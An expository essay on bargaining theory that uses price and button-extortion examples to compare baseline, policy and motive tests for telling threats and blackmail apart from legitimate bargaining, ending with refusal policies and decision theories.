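# Threats and legitimate bargaining power: commitments and rules that reward trade but not blackmail

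## Bargaining, threats and commitments

Bargaining theory is the study of how parties who can all gain from an agreement divide that gain. Examples include wage talks, house sales, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements. In each case, a range of deals would leave every party better off than no deal, but the parties prefer different deals within that range.

A bargainer can press for better terms by being ready to walk away, in which case the other side loses only what the deal would have brought it. A bargainer can also threaten harm, such as publishing private photographs unless paid. Most people accept walking away as part of doing business but consider extortion wrong. A sensible bargaining policy would respond to a walk-away and give nobody a reason to try extortion. Such a policy is hard to write down because the two kinds of pressure look almost the same mathematically.

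### A sale and its fair price

Suppose a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13. At a price p, the seller gains p − 5 and the buyer gains 13 − p. These gains are their payoffs, which measure how much each of them values an outcome. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the item, the buyer keeps her money, and both gain nothing. That pair of payoffs, (0, 0), is the disagreement point. A sale at any price from $5 to $13 lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no one can gain unless someone else loses. The example also has transferable utility, because money measures both payoffs and changing the price shifts gains from one side to the other dollar for dollar. The total gain is $8 at every price, so the buyer and seller are bargaining only over how to divide it.

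None of this picks out a price. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to do so. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each of whom knows the other's preferences in full. He described the preferences by utilities, numbers chosen so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. A utility scale, like a temperature scale, has no natural zero and no natural unit. Nash put each person's zero at the outcome of no cooperation and left the unit open. Then he laid down conditions for a solution:

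- There is no other available outcome that both people would prefer.
- Where the situation looks exactly alike from both sides, both gain equally.
- If the two would settle on some deal out of a long list, they settle on the same deal when other items drop off the list.

Only one rule meets all of these. It picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

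where u₁ and u₂ are the two payoffs from the deal and d₁ and d₂ the payoffs from disagreement.

The proof starts by rescaling each person's utility so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available outcome can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit inside a square that is symmetrical about the diagonal and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If everything in the square were available, (1, 1) would be the solution, because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal. By the last condition, it is still the solution after removing the outcomes that were not actually available.

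In the sale, the product (p − 5)(13 − p) is largest at a price of $9, where each side gains $4 and the product is 16, compared with 12 at $7 or $11. Whenever money is the common measure, Nash's rule gives both sides the same money profit. Without a common measure, the gains can look unequal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the units are arbitrary, so we can't conclude that Bill did better.

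The price in this formula depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the buyer can get the same item in another shop for $10, she gains $3 even if the talks fail. The seller still gains nothing if they fail, so the Nash price drops from $9 to $7.50. This is the plainest form of legitimate bargaining power, because the buyer needs the seller less but has done nothing to him.

But the price would also move if one side could lower the other's disagreement payoff. Nash ruled this out in 1950 by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped that assumption and extended the theory to threats.

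### The power to bind oneself

Nash's bargainers have equal skill and play no tricks, but the economist Thomas Schelling was interested in the tricks. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) pointed out that at any price inside the range, at least one party would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other party knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. Often the bargain is settled when one party makes it impossible for itself to concede any further.

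His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. In the smaller sale above, a buyer who could similarly bind herself to a price of $6 would get $7 of the $8.

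This is a commitment, a step that binds a party to a later action, even one it would then prefer to avoid. It has to be visible to the other side and hard to undo, and Schelling acknowledged that commitments often fail to meet these conditions. The house seller, for example, could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. In practice, people use weaker commitments. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less than $2 an hour, and governments make public statements that would embarrass them if they gave way. Both sides can commit themselves, and if they commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

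The buyer's commitment to pay no more than $16,000 is unconditional, because it holds whatever the seller does. A threat, in Schelling's usage, is a commitment to a reaction. The threatener binds himself to do something if the other side fails to comply, even though he would rather not do it when the moment comes. He can gain from this commitment because the other side may comply, and then he never has to act. If the other side doesn't comply, carrying out the threat no longer serves its purpose, and his only reason to do it is that he committed himself.

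Schelling distinguished threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is warning him, because she would want to call them anyway. Telling him that she will shoot is a threat. The warning gives him true information about her incentives, and she needs no special device to make it believable, only evidence that it is true.

Schelling found promises harder to define than threats. His best attempt was a commitment that the other party controls and can either enforce or release. Making one can be surprisingly difficult. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but the two may find no way to make the oath binding. Threats usually need a promise attached, because someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. A promise has to be carried out when it works,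 whereas a threat has to be carried out when it fails. Offering twice the bribe needed therefore wastes half of it, but threatening twice the harm needed wastes nothing if the other side believes the threat and gives in.

### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a minimal example of a threat. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Alice first chooses whether to threaten and how much to demand, then Bob pays or refuses, and then Alice decides whether to press the button.

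The economist Daniel Ellsberg had worked out a framework for cases like this long before. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) is the text of a lecture he gave on 10 March 1959, and it treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art under two names. His victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and his threatener whether to accept the result or punish. With the numbers from the button case filled in, the final holdings are:

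| | Alice accepts | Alice punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob complies | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $0 |
| Bob resists | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

In both rows, Alice is $500 better off if she doesn't press the button. This makes it easy for Bob to believe that paying will spare him, at least from this demand (she could still make another later). It also makes her threat hard to believe, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. If Bob is sure that she will reason this way, he refuses and keeps his money.

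Ellsberg considered this built-in implausibility the blackmailer's main problem and listed four ways around it. The blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably to the threat. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, much as the house buyer did. He can leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be. He can also appear irrational, which is easiest for people who really are irrational, such as Hitler in Ellsberg's example.

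Ordinary anger may also make threats credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) describes an experiment in which only some participants could send a one-way message before play. Threats changed what the players expected to receive, led to more punishment that was costly to the punisher, and deterred the other player from taking advantage. The paper attributes these effects to anger that depends on beliefs, so that words alone can partly commit the speaker. The experiment suggests that Bob would be unwise to conclude that Alice is bluffing just because she has no material incentive to carry out her threat.

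### The critical risk

So Bob has to put a probability on punishment. Call it q. If he pays, he has $9,000 for certain. If he refuses, he has $10,000 with probability 1 − q and nothing with probability q, which is worth 10,000 × (1 − q) on average. Paying is better when

9,000 > 10,000 × (1 − q), that is, when q > 10%.

This threshold is the critical risk, the highest chance of punishment at which the victim still does at least as well by resisting. In the button case it is the demand divided by the harm, $1,000/$10,000, or 10%. Schelling derived the same quantity from the threatener's side, as the smallest risk of punishment that makes a threat work. If compliance is worth 0 to the victim, unpunished defiance 1 and punishment −X, that risk is 1/(1 + X). Compared with paying, Bob gains $1,000 if he refuses and goes unpunished, and loses $9,000 if he is punished, so X is 9 and the critical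 risk is again 10%.

Because of this ratio, a blackmailer whose threat is not very believable can make up for it by asking for less. If Alice asks for $5,000, Bob should refuse unless he thinks she is more likely than not to press the button. If she asks for $100, a 1% risk is enough to make him indifferent between paying and refusing.

Some victims refuse whatever Alice threatens, perhaps because they didn't understand the message or she misjudged what they care about. If she always presses the button after a refusal, each refusal costs her $500 and each payment brings her $1,000, so threatening is profitable as long as more than one victim in three pays. Schelling showed that she can do better with what he called a fractional threat, in which she commits to a lottery that presses the button with a probability of just over 10% after a refusal. Paying is still Bob's better choice, but a refusal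 now costs Alice only about $50 on average, and she comes out ahead if about one victim in twenty pays. The result depends on refusals being unrelated to the size of the risk, which Schelling admitted was a somewhat special assumption. If some victims are more willing than others to take the risk, a fractional threat will also lose some of the payments that the full one would have secured.

Writers on threats disagree about whether it matters that the button hurts Bob twenty times as much as it hurts Alice. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote an early textbook of game theory, described plausible threats as those that hurt the victim more than the threatener. Schelling thought this was wrong. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat works if the owner of the old car believes him, even though the driver would lose more. Baumann, however, lists lopsided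 harm among the conditions that extortion needs to work well, along with a high ratio of what the threatener can gain to what he can lose. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out a threat matters only if the victim might refuse. Schelling conceded that allowing for error moves his theory part of the way toward Luce and Raiffa's view.

Retaliation works the same way, by making a threat more expensive to carry out. Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and assumes he will certainly use it if Alice uses hers. Pressing her button now costs Alice $2,500 in total. If she always carries out the threat, more than five in seven victims must pay for her to make a profit.

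### A policy for both cases

The critical risk calculation determines Bob's best response to a threat that has already been made. But if Alice knows that Bob always takes the best option in front of him, she only has to make her threat more than 10% believable, and so does anyone else who can threaten him. Baumann argues that giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because it signals to third parties that they could try the same. Striking a good bargain with a trading partner doesn't invite threats and, if anything, attracts more trade.

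The natural policy of refusing whenever someone applies pressure would also block trades that benefit both sides. A seller who says he will take $9 or keep the item is applying pressure. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes trade talks as a series of repeated threats in which each offer carries an implicit threat to walk away. If the buyer refuses the $9 offer on principle, the buyer and seller each lose a $4 gain without protecting anyone.

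Schelling's definition of a threat does not separate the two cases cleanly. If the seller binds himself to a price of $12, he has committed to refusing $9, even though selling at $9 would leave him better off than keeping the item. He too has therefore committed to an act he would rather not perform. Real negotiations can also mix the two kinds of pressure. Schelling describes two countries in an ordinary negotiation over tariffs on cheese and automobiles, until one threatens to change some other tariff purely as punishment. A threat that would have been awkward to make on its own becomes easy to make as part of a legitimate negotiation.

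Baumann notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, so payoffs alone don't distinguish the two either. If the disagreement point is the pressed button, with Alice at $9,500 and Bob at nothing, they have a surplus of $10,500 to divide. Any payment from Bob below $10,000 then leaves both better off than disagreement would, just as any price between $5 and $13 does in the sale. If the disagreement point is instead the situation before Alice said anything, with $10,000 each, there is no surplus. Every dollar Alice gains is one Bob loses, so he has no reason to negotiate. A buyer who refuses a price of $12 keeps what she had, while Bob ends up with nothing if he refuses and Alice carries out her threat. To treat the two cases differently, a policy needs a baseline for judging each proposal, and Baumann concedes that the usual candidate, a "default option",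 is a vague notion.

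## Tests that tell a threat from an offer

An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they don't. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener points out in his encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that applying these definitions requires first choosing a baseline for comparison. Writers on threats disagree about how to choose it, and some have tried to do without one.

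### Expected and moral baselines

Modern work on the question starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion. He distinguished the expected baseline, which is the normal course of events, from the moral baseline, which is the course of events that morality requires.

Alice's proposal to Bob is a threat on both baselines. She doesn't normally destroy people's savings and has no right to, so Bob has $10,000 on either baseline, and she proposes to leave him with nothing if he refuses. The seller's proposal is an offer on both baselines, provided the seller has no duty to sell. A buyer who turns the item down at $9 is where she would have been anyway, and one who accepts is $4 better off.

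In Nozick's best-known example, the two baselines give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the expected beating, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, which is no beating and no slavery. On Kiener's account, Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the moral one, so the owner is threatening him. Daniel Lyons objected in 1975 to giving the recipient's preference this role. Alan Wertheimer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, kept several baselines and chose between them based on the purpose of the inquiry.

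The moral baseline is hard to use in a bargaining rule because the two sides can't classify a proposal until they settle what they owe each other, which is often what they are arguing about. Suppose the item in the sale is a medicine. If the seller has a duty to let a sick buyer have it at cost, asking $9 for it is a threat; without that duty, it's an offer. The expected baseline avoids this argument, but someone can shift it by doing enough harm. For example, the slave owner's proposal looks like an offer only because he has beaten the slave every previous morning.

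### Comparing values

Hillel Steiner proposed a more exact test in 1975, which Robert Stevens describes and criticises in *Coercive Offers* (1988). The test uses three values, all from the recipient's point of view: a is the value of complying with the proposal, b the value of not complying, and n the value of what would have happened with no proposal.

- An offer has a > b = n.
- A threat has n > a > b.
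- A "throffer", which mixes the two, has a > n > b.

In the button case, Bob has $10,000 if Alice never makes the demand, $9,000 if he complies, and nothing if he refuses and she carries out the threat, which is the order for a threat. In the sale at $9, the buyer gains $4 by accepting and nothing if the offer is refused or never made, which is the order for an offer.

Stevens found that the test fails when a proposal isn't attractive or frightening enough to work. Someone who offers a handful of beans for a cow has made an offer, but the cow's owner would rather keep her cow, so b is greater than a and the proposal fits none of the three patterns. The test also fails for a seller who asks $14 for the item in our sale, and for a robber who demands money and threatens only a scolding. If Alice's button destroyed just $300, Bob would do better to refuse her, but she would still be threatening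 him. Stevens also describes a man who says he will kill the cow's owner unless she takes the beans. The values match the pattern for a pure threat, although he is also offering beans.

Stevens's repair is to compare each action separately, with the proposal and without it. Here are Bob's holdings:

| | With Alice's demand | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob sends $1,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob sends nothing | $0 | $10,000 |

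Sending the money costs Bob the same with or without the demand, but the demand makes not sending it worse for him. A proposal is a threat if it makes one action worse and leaves the other unchanged, an offer if it makes one better and leaves the other unchanged, and a throffer if it makes one better and the other worse. The seller's $14 proposal now correctly counts as an offer. Without it, a buyer who handed over $14 would get nothing in return, whereas with it she gets an item worth $13 to her. That makes paying better than it was, though she should still decline.

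The column for what happens without the proposal uses the expected baseline again, so it has the same problem. Stevens imagines a highwayman who points a gun at a traveller and says he is going to kill her. Later he says, "Your money or your life." By then she expects to die whatever she does, so the second message makes one of her options better and neither worse. By Stevens's test, it is an offer. Stevens accepts this, and because doing the robbery in two steps makes it no better, he concludes that offers can be coercive too.

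That conclusion may be right about coercion, but Alice could exploit Bob if he relied on it. If he refused threats and considered offers, she would only need to announce that she was going to press the button, wait a while, and then offer not to press it in exchange for payment. To guard against this, Bob has to set his baseline before her first message.

Price rises are also hard to classify. In another of Nozick's examples, a dealer who normally sells an addict drugs for $20 will now supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. If the addict has no other supplier, this is a throffer by Stevens's test. Stevens concedes that it looks more like a new and worse offer, and that his test counts any price rise by a monopolist as a throffer too. Harry Frankfurt had proposed in 1973 that the baseline should be what remains without the proposer's intervention. The lecture handout *Coercion*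 (2026) gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. By Frankfurt's baseline, refusing leaves them no worse off, because they would have none of his goods either way.

Stevens replies that the subtraction test fails when the proposer applies pressure by doing nothing. A parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. Subtracting the parent's intervention leaves no pocket money, so the test wrongly classifies the parent's threat as an offer. Frankfurt added conditions to cover such cases: the recipient must depend on the proposer for the benefit, must need it, and must face unfair terms for getting it. Against the need condition, Stevens argues that a man who owes a million dollars and will repay it only in return for a favour is threatening his creditor, even if she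 is rich enough not to need the money. Against the unfairness condition, he describes an employer who threatens to dismiss an embezzler unless she stops stealing, which is a fair demand.

### Defining blackmail without a default

In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) hoped to do without baselines. He wanted decision rules that would resist blackmail but still allow negotiation. He starts with someone who commits to do X unless you do Y. Doing X is against that person's interest, and they wouldn't do it if they knew that you would never do Y. You would prefer that they had not made the commitment.

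Alice's demand fits this description, and so does a former lover's promise to publish letters, embarrassing to both parties, unless the other one pays. But hard bargaining fits it too. In Armstrong's example, an owner who values an object at £9 commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. The seller who binds himself to a price of $12 also fits, because he wouldn't turn down $9 if he knew the buyer would never pay more, and the buyer wishes he hadn't bound himself. Armstrong could find no formal difference between the two kinds of case.

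Most of the replies reintroduced a baseline. Richard Kennaway argued that a blackmail victim is worse off than if the threat had never been made, whether or not she gives in, while a buyer who declines is no worse off than before. Armstrong answered that the buyer is worse off than if the seller hadn't committed himself. Kennaway replied that she is no worse off than if the talks had never begun, and that the situation before the talks is an objective fact. Armstrong thought people rarely agree on what that situation is, especially when they have dealt with each other for years. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that it may also be changing. If a landslide is already heading for your house when the talks begin, the starting point includes losing the house. He asked what distinguishes the landslide from an opponent whose way of making decisions will also lead to harm.

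Oscar Cunningham suggested that blackmail and trade are both problems of dividing a gain, and differ in which division stands out as natural. In the button example, the disagreement point is that Alice presses the button. If she leaves it alone, she saves $500 and Bob saves $10,000, for a surplus of $10,500. The obvious division is for each to keep what they saved, so Bob pays nothing. A person who always insists on the obvious division would therefore refuse Alice and still buy the item at $9. But the test now depends on which division counts as obvious, just as it depended on the choice of baseline before. Armstrong admitted that he was having great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo, and called this an interesting result.

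*Extortion and trade negotiations* accepts that a default is needed and lists the conditions that make a situation extortion once the default is given. In the table, the seller holds out for $12 but would sell at $9 if he backed down. The amounts for the sale are gains.

| Condition | Button; default is no demand | Seller's $12; default is no sale | Seller's $12; default is a sale at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
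| The victim's surrender is the threatener's best outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surrender is worse for the victim than the default | Yes ($9,000 against $10,000) | No ($1 against $0) | Yes ($1 against $4) |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than backing down or the default | Yes ($9,500 against $10,000) | No (it equals the default) | Yes ($0 against $4) |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the victim than the default | Yes ($0 against $10,000) | No ($0 against $0) | Yes ($0 against $4) |

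The seller does the same thing in both right-hand columns. If both sides had assumed that he would sell at $9, his behaviour meets every condition for extortion.

Real disputes are often about what the default is. In one of the post's examples, managers want to cut pay. The union takes the company's long-standing policy of decent pay as the default, while the managers say the default is a profitable company in a declining industry. In another, two people hold food and water, and both will die if they don't trade. It's unclear whether a default can be an outcome that neither would ever allow. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* separates demands backed by harm from demands backed by wrecking a shared deal, and it too bases the difference on the default point. The earlier post suggests that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because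 people can adjust to a default once they know it. That helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, but a stranger making a one-off threat has no reason to agree to a default.

### The policy test

Another approach is to ask what reputation the recipient would like to have. Recipients are worse off if other people expect them to pay extorters, but better off if other people expect them to pay in a trade. A participant in the discussion of *implicit extortion*, an essay about learning systems that fall into paying extorters, proposed this as a possible definition of extortion.

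If Alice expects Bob to pay, she makes her demand and he ends up with $9,000. If she expects him to refuse, she has nothing to gain from threatening him, and he keeps $10,000. Bob does better when she expects him to refuse, so her demand is extortion. If the seller expects the buyer to refuse every price, he won't approach her and she loses a $4 gain, so the sale is trade.

The test also gives an answer for Nesov's landslide. According to the same discussion, a threat occurs because the person making it expects you to respond, whereas rain doesn't depend on whether you would carry an umbrella. A landslide doesn't depend on your response either. The test works even when nobody states a threat. In one of the essay's examples, someone asks for $100 every day and launches a costly cyberattack on any day the money doesn't arrive. A system that learns by trial and error may find that paying works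 best, but it would still be better off if the attacker had expected it never to pay.

The policy test distinguishes between withholding a hamburger from someone who won't pay $5 and padlocking someone's storage unit until they pay $60, though one sceptic in the discussion doubted that there was any clear line between the two. Someone known for never paying for hamburgers won't get any, but if they are known for never paying to remove padlocks, people will probably padlock their unit less often.

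The test has more trouble with prices. Suppose the seller asks $12 but would come down to $9 if he expected the buyer to refuse $12. She gains $1 if he expects her to pay $12 and $4 if he expects her to refuse, so his asking price counts as extortion. Many people would agree that $12 is extortion. But the buyer would also be better off if he expected her to refuse $9 and accept $8, or to refuse $8 and accept $7. Unless something limits the policies she may consider, any price that leaves the seller a profit he could be made to give up counts as extortion.

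Cunningham had offered a similar test in the earlier discussion, in which a commitment was blackmail if it made you wish you had first visibly committed to refusing its demand. Armstrong objected that this covered every example he had come up with. The policy test therefore works as a definition when the only choice is whether to pay at all, as with Alice's button, but applying it to prices requires already knowing which refusals are reasonable.

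The test can also mistake a threat for an offer. Suppose Alice threatens everyone she meets, without considering whether they are likely to pay, and always presses the button if they refuse. Then Bob ends up with $9,000 if she expects him to pay and nothing if she expects him to refuse. In his dealings with her alone, he is better off with a reputation for paying, so the test classifies her demand as trade. It classifies the demand as a threat only if Bob also takes into account the other people who might threaten him once they hear that he pays. *Implicit extortion* makes a similar distinction between paying one committed extorter, which usually has the best consequences, and having a policy of paying, which is a bad mistake.

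### The motive test

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* says that philosophers since Nozick have mostly explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes. The motive test depends instead on the threatener's reasons, and counts an act as a threat if the actor would choose it only to influence the target. This test is close to Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. It can also supply a baseline. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the default option might be what the actor would have done if they were only maximising their own utility, and some bargaining theorists define their fallback points similarly.

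Alice would not spend $500 to ruin Bob if doing so had no effect on his behavior, so her proposal is a threat. The seller would turn down $4 for an item worth $5 to him even if he had no hope of a better bid, so his refusal is not a threat. But if he turns down $9 because he is holding out for $12, he is giving up a $4 gain to get the buyer to raise her bid, and by this test he is threatening her. Ordinary haggling therefore includes both threats and honest refusals. A refusal becomes a threat when the offer is better than the refuser's true limit, which the other side usually can't see.

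Schelling's condition that the threatener must prefer not to carry out the penalty faces a more general objection about hidden motives. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) reports the complaint that we would have to know a speaker's true intentions before we could call a statement a threat. Nozick added that someone can make a threat while secretly hoping for resistance. For example, a leader might announce that his country will annex a piece of land it has always wanted unless his neighbour withdraws her forces. He is surely threatening her, even though he would be glad of the excuse. The article replies that Schelling's condition concerns the intention the speaker communicates, so feigned reluctance is enough. This preserves the ordinary use of the word "threat", but it is less helpful to a victim who wants to know whether refusing would have kept her safe.

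The motive test can also give different results for two bargains that present the same choice to the person receiving the proposal. Suppose Jones can't stand Smith's television watching, and Smith will stop for a fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Gorr's discussion of this case in connection with an account on which Smith's proposal counts as coercive. Under the motive test, Smith is selling something he values if he enjoys watching, but he is threatening Jones if he turned the set on only so that she would pay him to turn it off.

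This seems to be the right distinction for a bargaining policy, because refusing to pay would have removed only the second Smith's reason to watch. But by this test the slave owner isn't making a threat either, since he would have beaten the slave anyway. And if victims pay only people who really want to do harm, threateners have a reason to become such people, or at least to pretend they are.

### Rejecting a low offer

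The hardest case for these tests is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing.

Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder has announced that she will reject anything below $5. The proposer offers her $2 anyway. Rejecting it costs her $2 and costs him $8. She would accept if she had no hope of influencing him or anyone else and took no pleasure in punishing him, so her declared intention to reject is a threat by the motive test. The policy test gives the same result from the proposer's side. If she expected him never to offer more than $2, she would have no reason to hold out, and he would keep $8 instead of $5. With an accepted $2 offer as the default, her behaviour also meets all four conditions for extortion in *Extortion and trade negotiations*.

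Hardly anyone thinks of the responder as an extorter. Most people would say she is standing up for a fair share and the proposer is taking advantage. The policy test also supports this view, since she is better off if he expects her to refuse $2. Each player counts as extorting the other, depending on whose reputation we consider. If both followed a rule of ignoring threats as the motive test defines them, the proposer would offer one cent and disregard her warning, and she would have no legitimate way to change his mind.

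Armstrong put a version of this point to his critics with an example in which someone owns an object that can save your civilisation and will reject any price below 99.9% of the civilisation's value, though you are "at liberty to refuse". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory, replied that this was a problem of dividing gains from trade. He thought that if 50% were the fair division, it would quite likely be rational to refuse anything noticeably worse. He left open whether a finished theory would treat this as the same problem as blackmail.

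Another participant, wedrifid, proposed, about two-thirds seriously, that "blackmail" is what deciding to reject an offer in an ultimatum game feels like from the inside. On this view, people first decide that the terms are too bad to accept and then use the word to express that decision, so it can't also be their reason for rejecting the offer.

Setting the baseline at the fair point gives the verdicts most people want. If the fair point is an even split of $10, a responder who rejects $2 is defending it, and one who rejects $5 because she wants $8 is making a threat. But this only moves the disagreement to what counts as fair. If the proposer earned the $10 and thinks $2 is generous, both players will use the same test and each will conclude that the other is making threats.

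### Strikes, boycotts and prosecution

A worker who quits for a better job would leave no matter what her employer did. A striker usually wants to keep her job and stops work to change the terms, so a strike is a threat by the motive test. It is also a threat by the policy test, because an employer known for never conceding to strikes would probably face fewer of them. If workers have a right to withhold their labour, however, a strike is not a threat on a moral baseline. Boycotts work the same way. A customer who stays away until the owner changes his policy is making a threat, unlike one who stays away because she finds the shop repellent. *Extortion and trade negotiations* notes that many civil rights boycotts would count as extortion, depending on the default, and that it is possible to extort fair treatment from someone.

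Criminal law also contains many threats in this sense. Prosecuting a burglar costs the state money, so to the extent that the state does it only to deter, the prospect of prosecution is a threat by the motive test. Burglars would also be better off if the state expected punishment to have no effect on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people consider this kind of coercion justified because it makes private cooperation possible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reaches a similar view by considering whether the average person gains from the practice. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion of an egoist who would otherwise walk past, but most people have reason to want them.

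Here is how the tests classify the main cases:

| | Expected baseline | Moral baseline | Policy test | Motive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Seller refuses $4 | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| Seller holds out for $12 | No threat | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner's proposal | No threat | Threat | No threat | No threat |
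| Responder rejects $2 | Threat | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| Strike or boycott | Threat | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| Prosecution of burglars | No threat | No threat | Threat | Threat |
| Selling silence about a crime | Threat | No threat | Threat | Threat |

These verdicts, especially those in the expected column, depend on several assumptions. The buyer expected no sale, but the seller would lower his price if he expected her to refuse. The proposer expected the responder to accept, and an even split is fair. Workers and customers have a right to withdraw. Punishment is the normal result of burglary, but its only purpose is deterrence. The person selling silence would otherwise have kept quiet without being paid.

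The policy and motive tests agree in every row, and differ mainly when one side ignores how the other will respond, as in the case where Alice threatens everyone. The moral baseline is the only one that doesn't count the responder, the strikers and the boycotters as making threats. Unfortunately, it doesn't count the person selling silence as making one either. If reporting a crime is permissible, or even a duty, a blackmailer who asks for money to keep quiet isn't proposing to wrong the criminal by reporting him if he refuses. Stevens took this as an argument against moral baselines. We call the blackmailer's proposal a threat whether the secret is an affair she ought to keep to herself or a crime she ought to report.

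Some defenders of moral tests have responded by also requiring a proper connection between the threatened act and the demand. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless he enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting the crimes would be legitimate, but on this view the proposal is not, because the report has no proper connection with enrolling in the trial. The requirement rules out blackmail but allows strikes, since a stoppage concerns the work the strikers are bargaining over. It does not specify what makes a connection proper.

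## Refusing threats as a policy

Once Bob has decided that a demand is a threat, by whichever test, he still has to choose whether to give in. A refusal policy settles that choice in advance. It is a lasting and visible disposition to refuse, and it protects him because the threatener has nothing to gain. If the policy works perfectly, nobody threatens him and he never has to refuse.

### How many people have to refuse

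Suppose Alice threatens many people without knowing which of them will pay, and always punishes those who don't. A share r of them refuse. Each payment brings her the demand D, and each refusal costs her c, the price of carrying out the threat. Her average profit per target is

(1 − r) × D − r × c,

which falls below zero once

r > D / (D + c).

With a demand of $1,000 and a cost of $500, threats stop paying when more than two-thirds of the targets refuse. It makes no difference to Alice whether two-thirds of people always refuse or everyone refuses two-thirds of the time. The threshold moves a lot with the details:

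| Situation | Demand | Cost of punishing | Share of refusals at which Alice breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button case | $1,000 | $500 | 67% |
| Alice asks for more | $5,000 | $500 | 91% |
| Every victim retaliates | $1,000 | $2,500 | 29% |
| Alice presses the button after only one refusal in ten | $1,000 | about $50 | 95% |
| Punishing is free | $1,000 | $0 | 100% |

A larger demand raises the threshold, although it presumably also makes more people refuse. If punishing is free, one payer among a million targets makes the campaign profitable. If everyone refuses, Alice breaks even, so she might still continue out of spite or boredom.

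Threats become unprofitable at a lower rate of refusal if each one costs Alice something before she knows the answer, such as a risk of arrest. If that cost is k, the threshold drops to (D − k)/(D + c). If k is $50 and punishing people who refuse costs her nothing, Alice starts losing money once more than 95% of people refuse.

Refusing is a sacrifice when fewer than two-thirds of targets refuse. Suppose half do. Alice still makes an average of $250 per target, so she continues, and each refuser loses $10,000 while each payer loses $1,000. Unless Bob's refusal brings the total past two-thirds, he loses $9,000 more than if he had paid, and the next person faces the same threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares anti-extortion measures to a public goods game, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute but each would rather leave it to others.

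Bob can avoid this problem if Alice can see that he is a refuser, because she then leaves him alone no matter how many other people pay. He may also have an ordinary reason to build a reputation for refusing. If he refuses Alice and she ruins him, he is $9,000 worse off than if he had paid, but he comes out ahead if his refusal prevents more than nine later demands of $1,000 (assuming he earns his savings back, so there is something to extort).

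No such reason exists for a single threat that nobody else will ever hear about. Bob would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses, because then Alice might not have approached him. Now that she has, whether he should still refuse depends on how a rational person makes decisions, which is disputed.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

The main decision theories agree that a rational person weighs the possible outcomes of an act by their probabilities, but they disagree about what she should imagine changing when she compares acts.

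- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** she imagines her act changing, along with its effects, and holds everything else fixed. She picks the act with the best effects.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** she imagines learning that she will perform the act, and updates all her other beliefs to match. She picks the act that would be the best news.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT):** she imagines her decision procedure producing the act, and changes everything that depends on what the procedure produces, including other people's accurate predictions of it. She picks the output with the best results.

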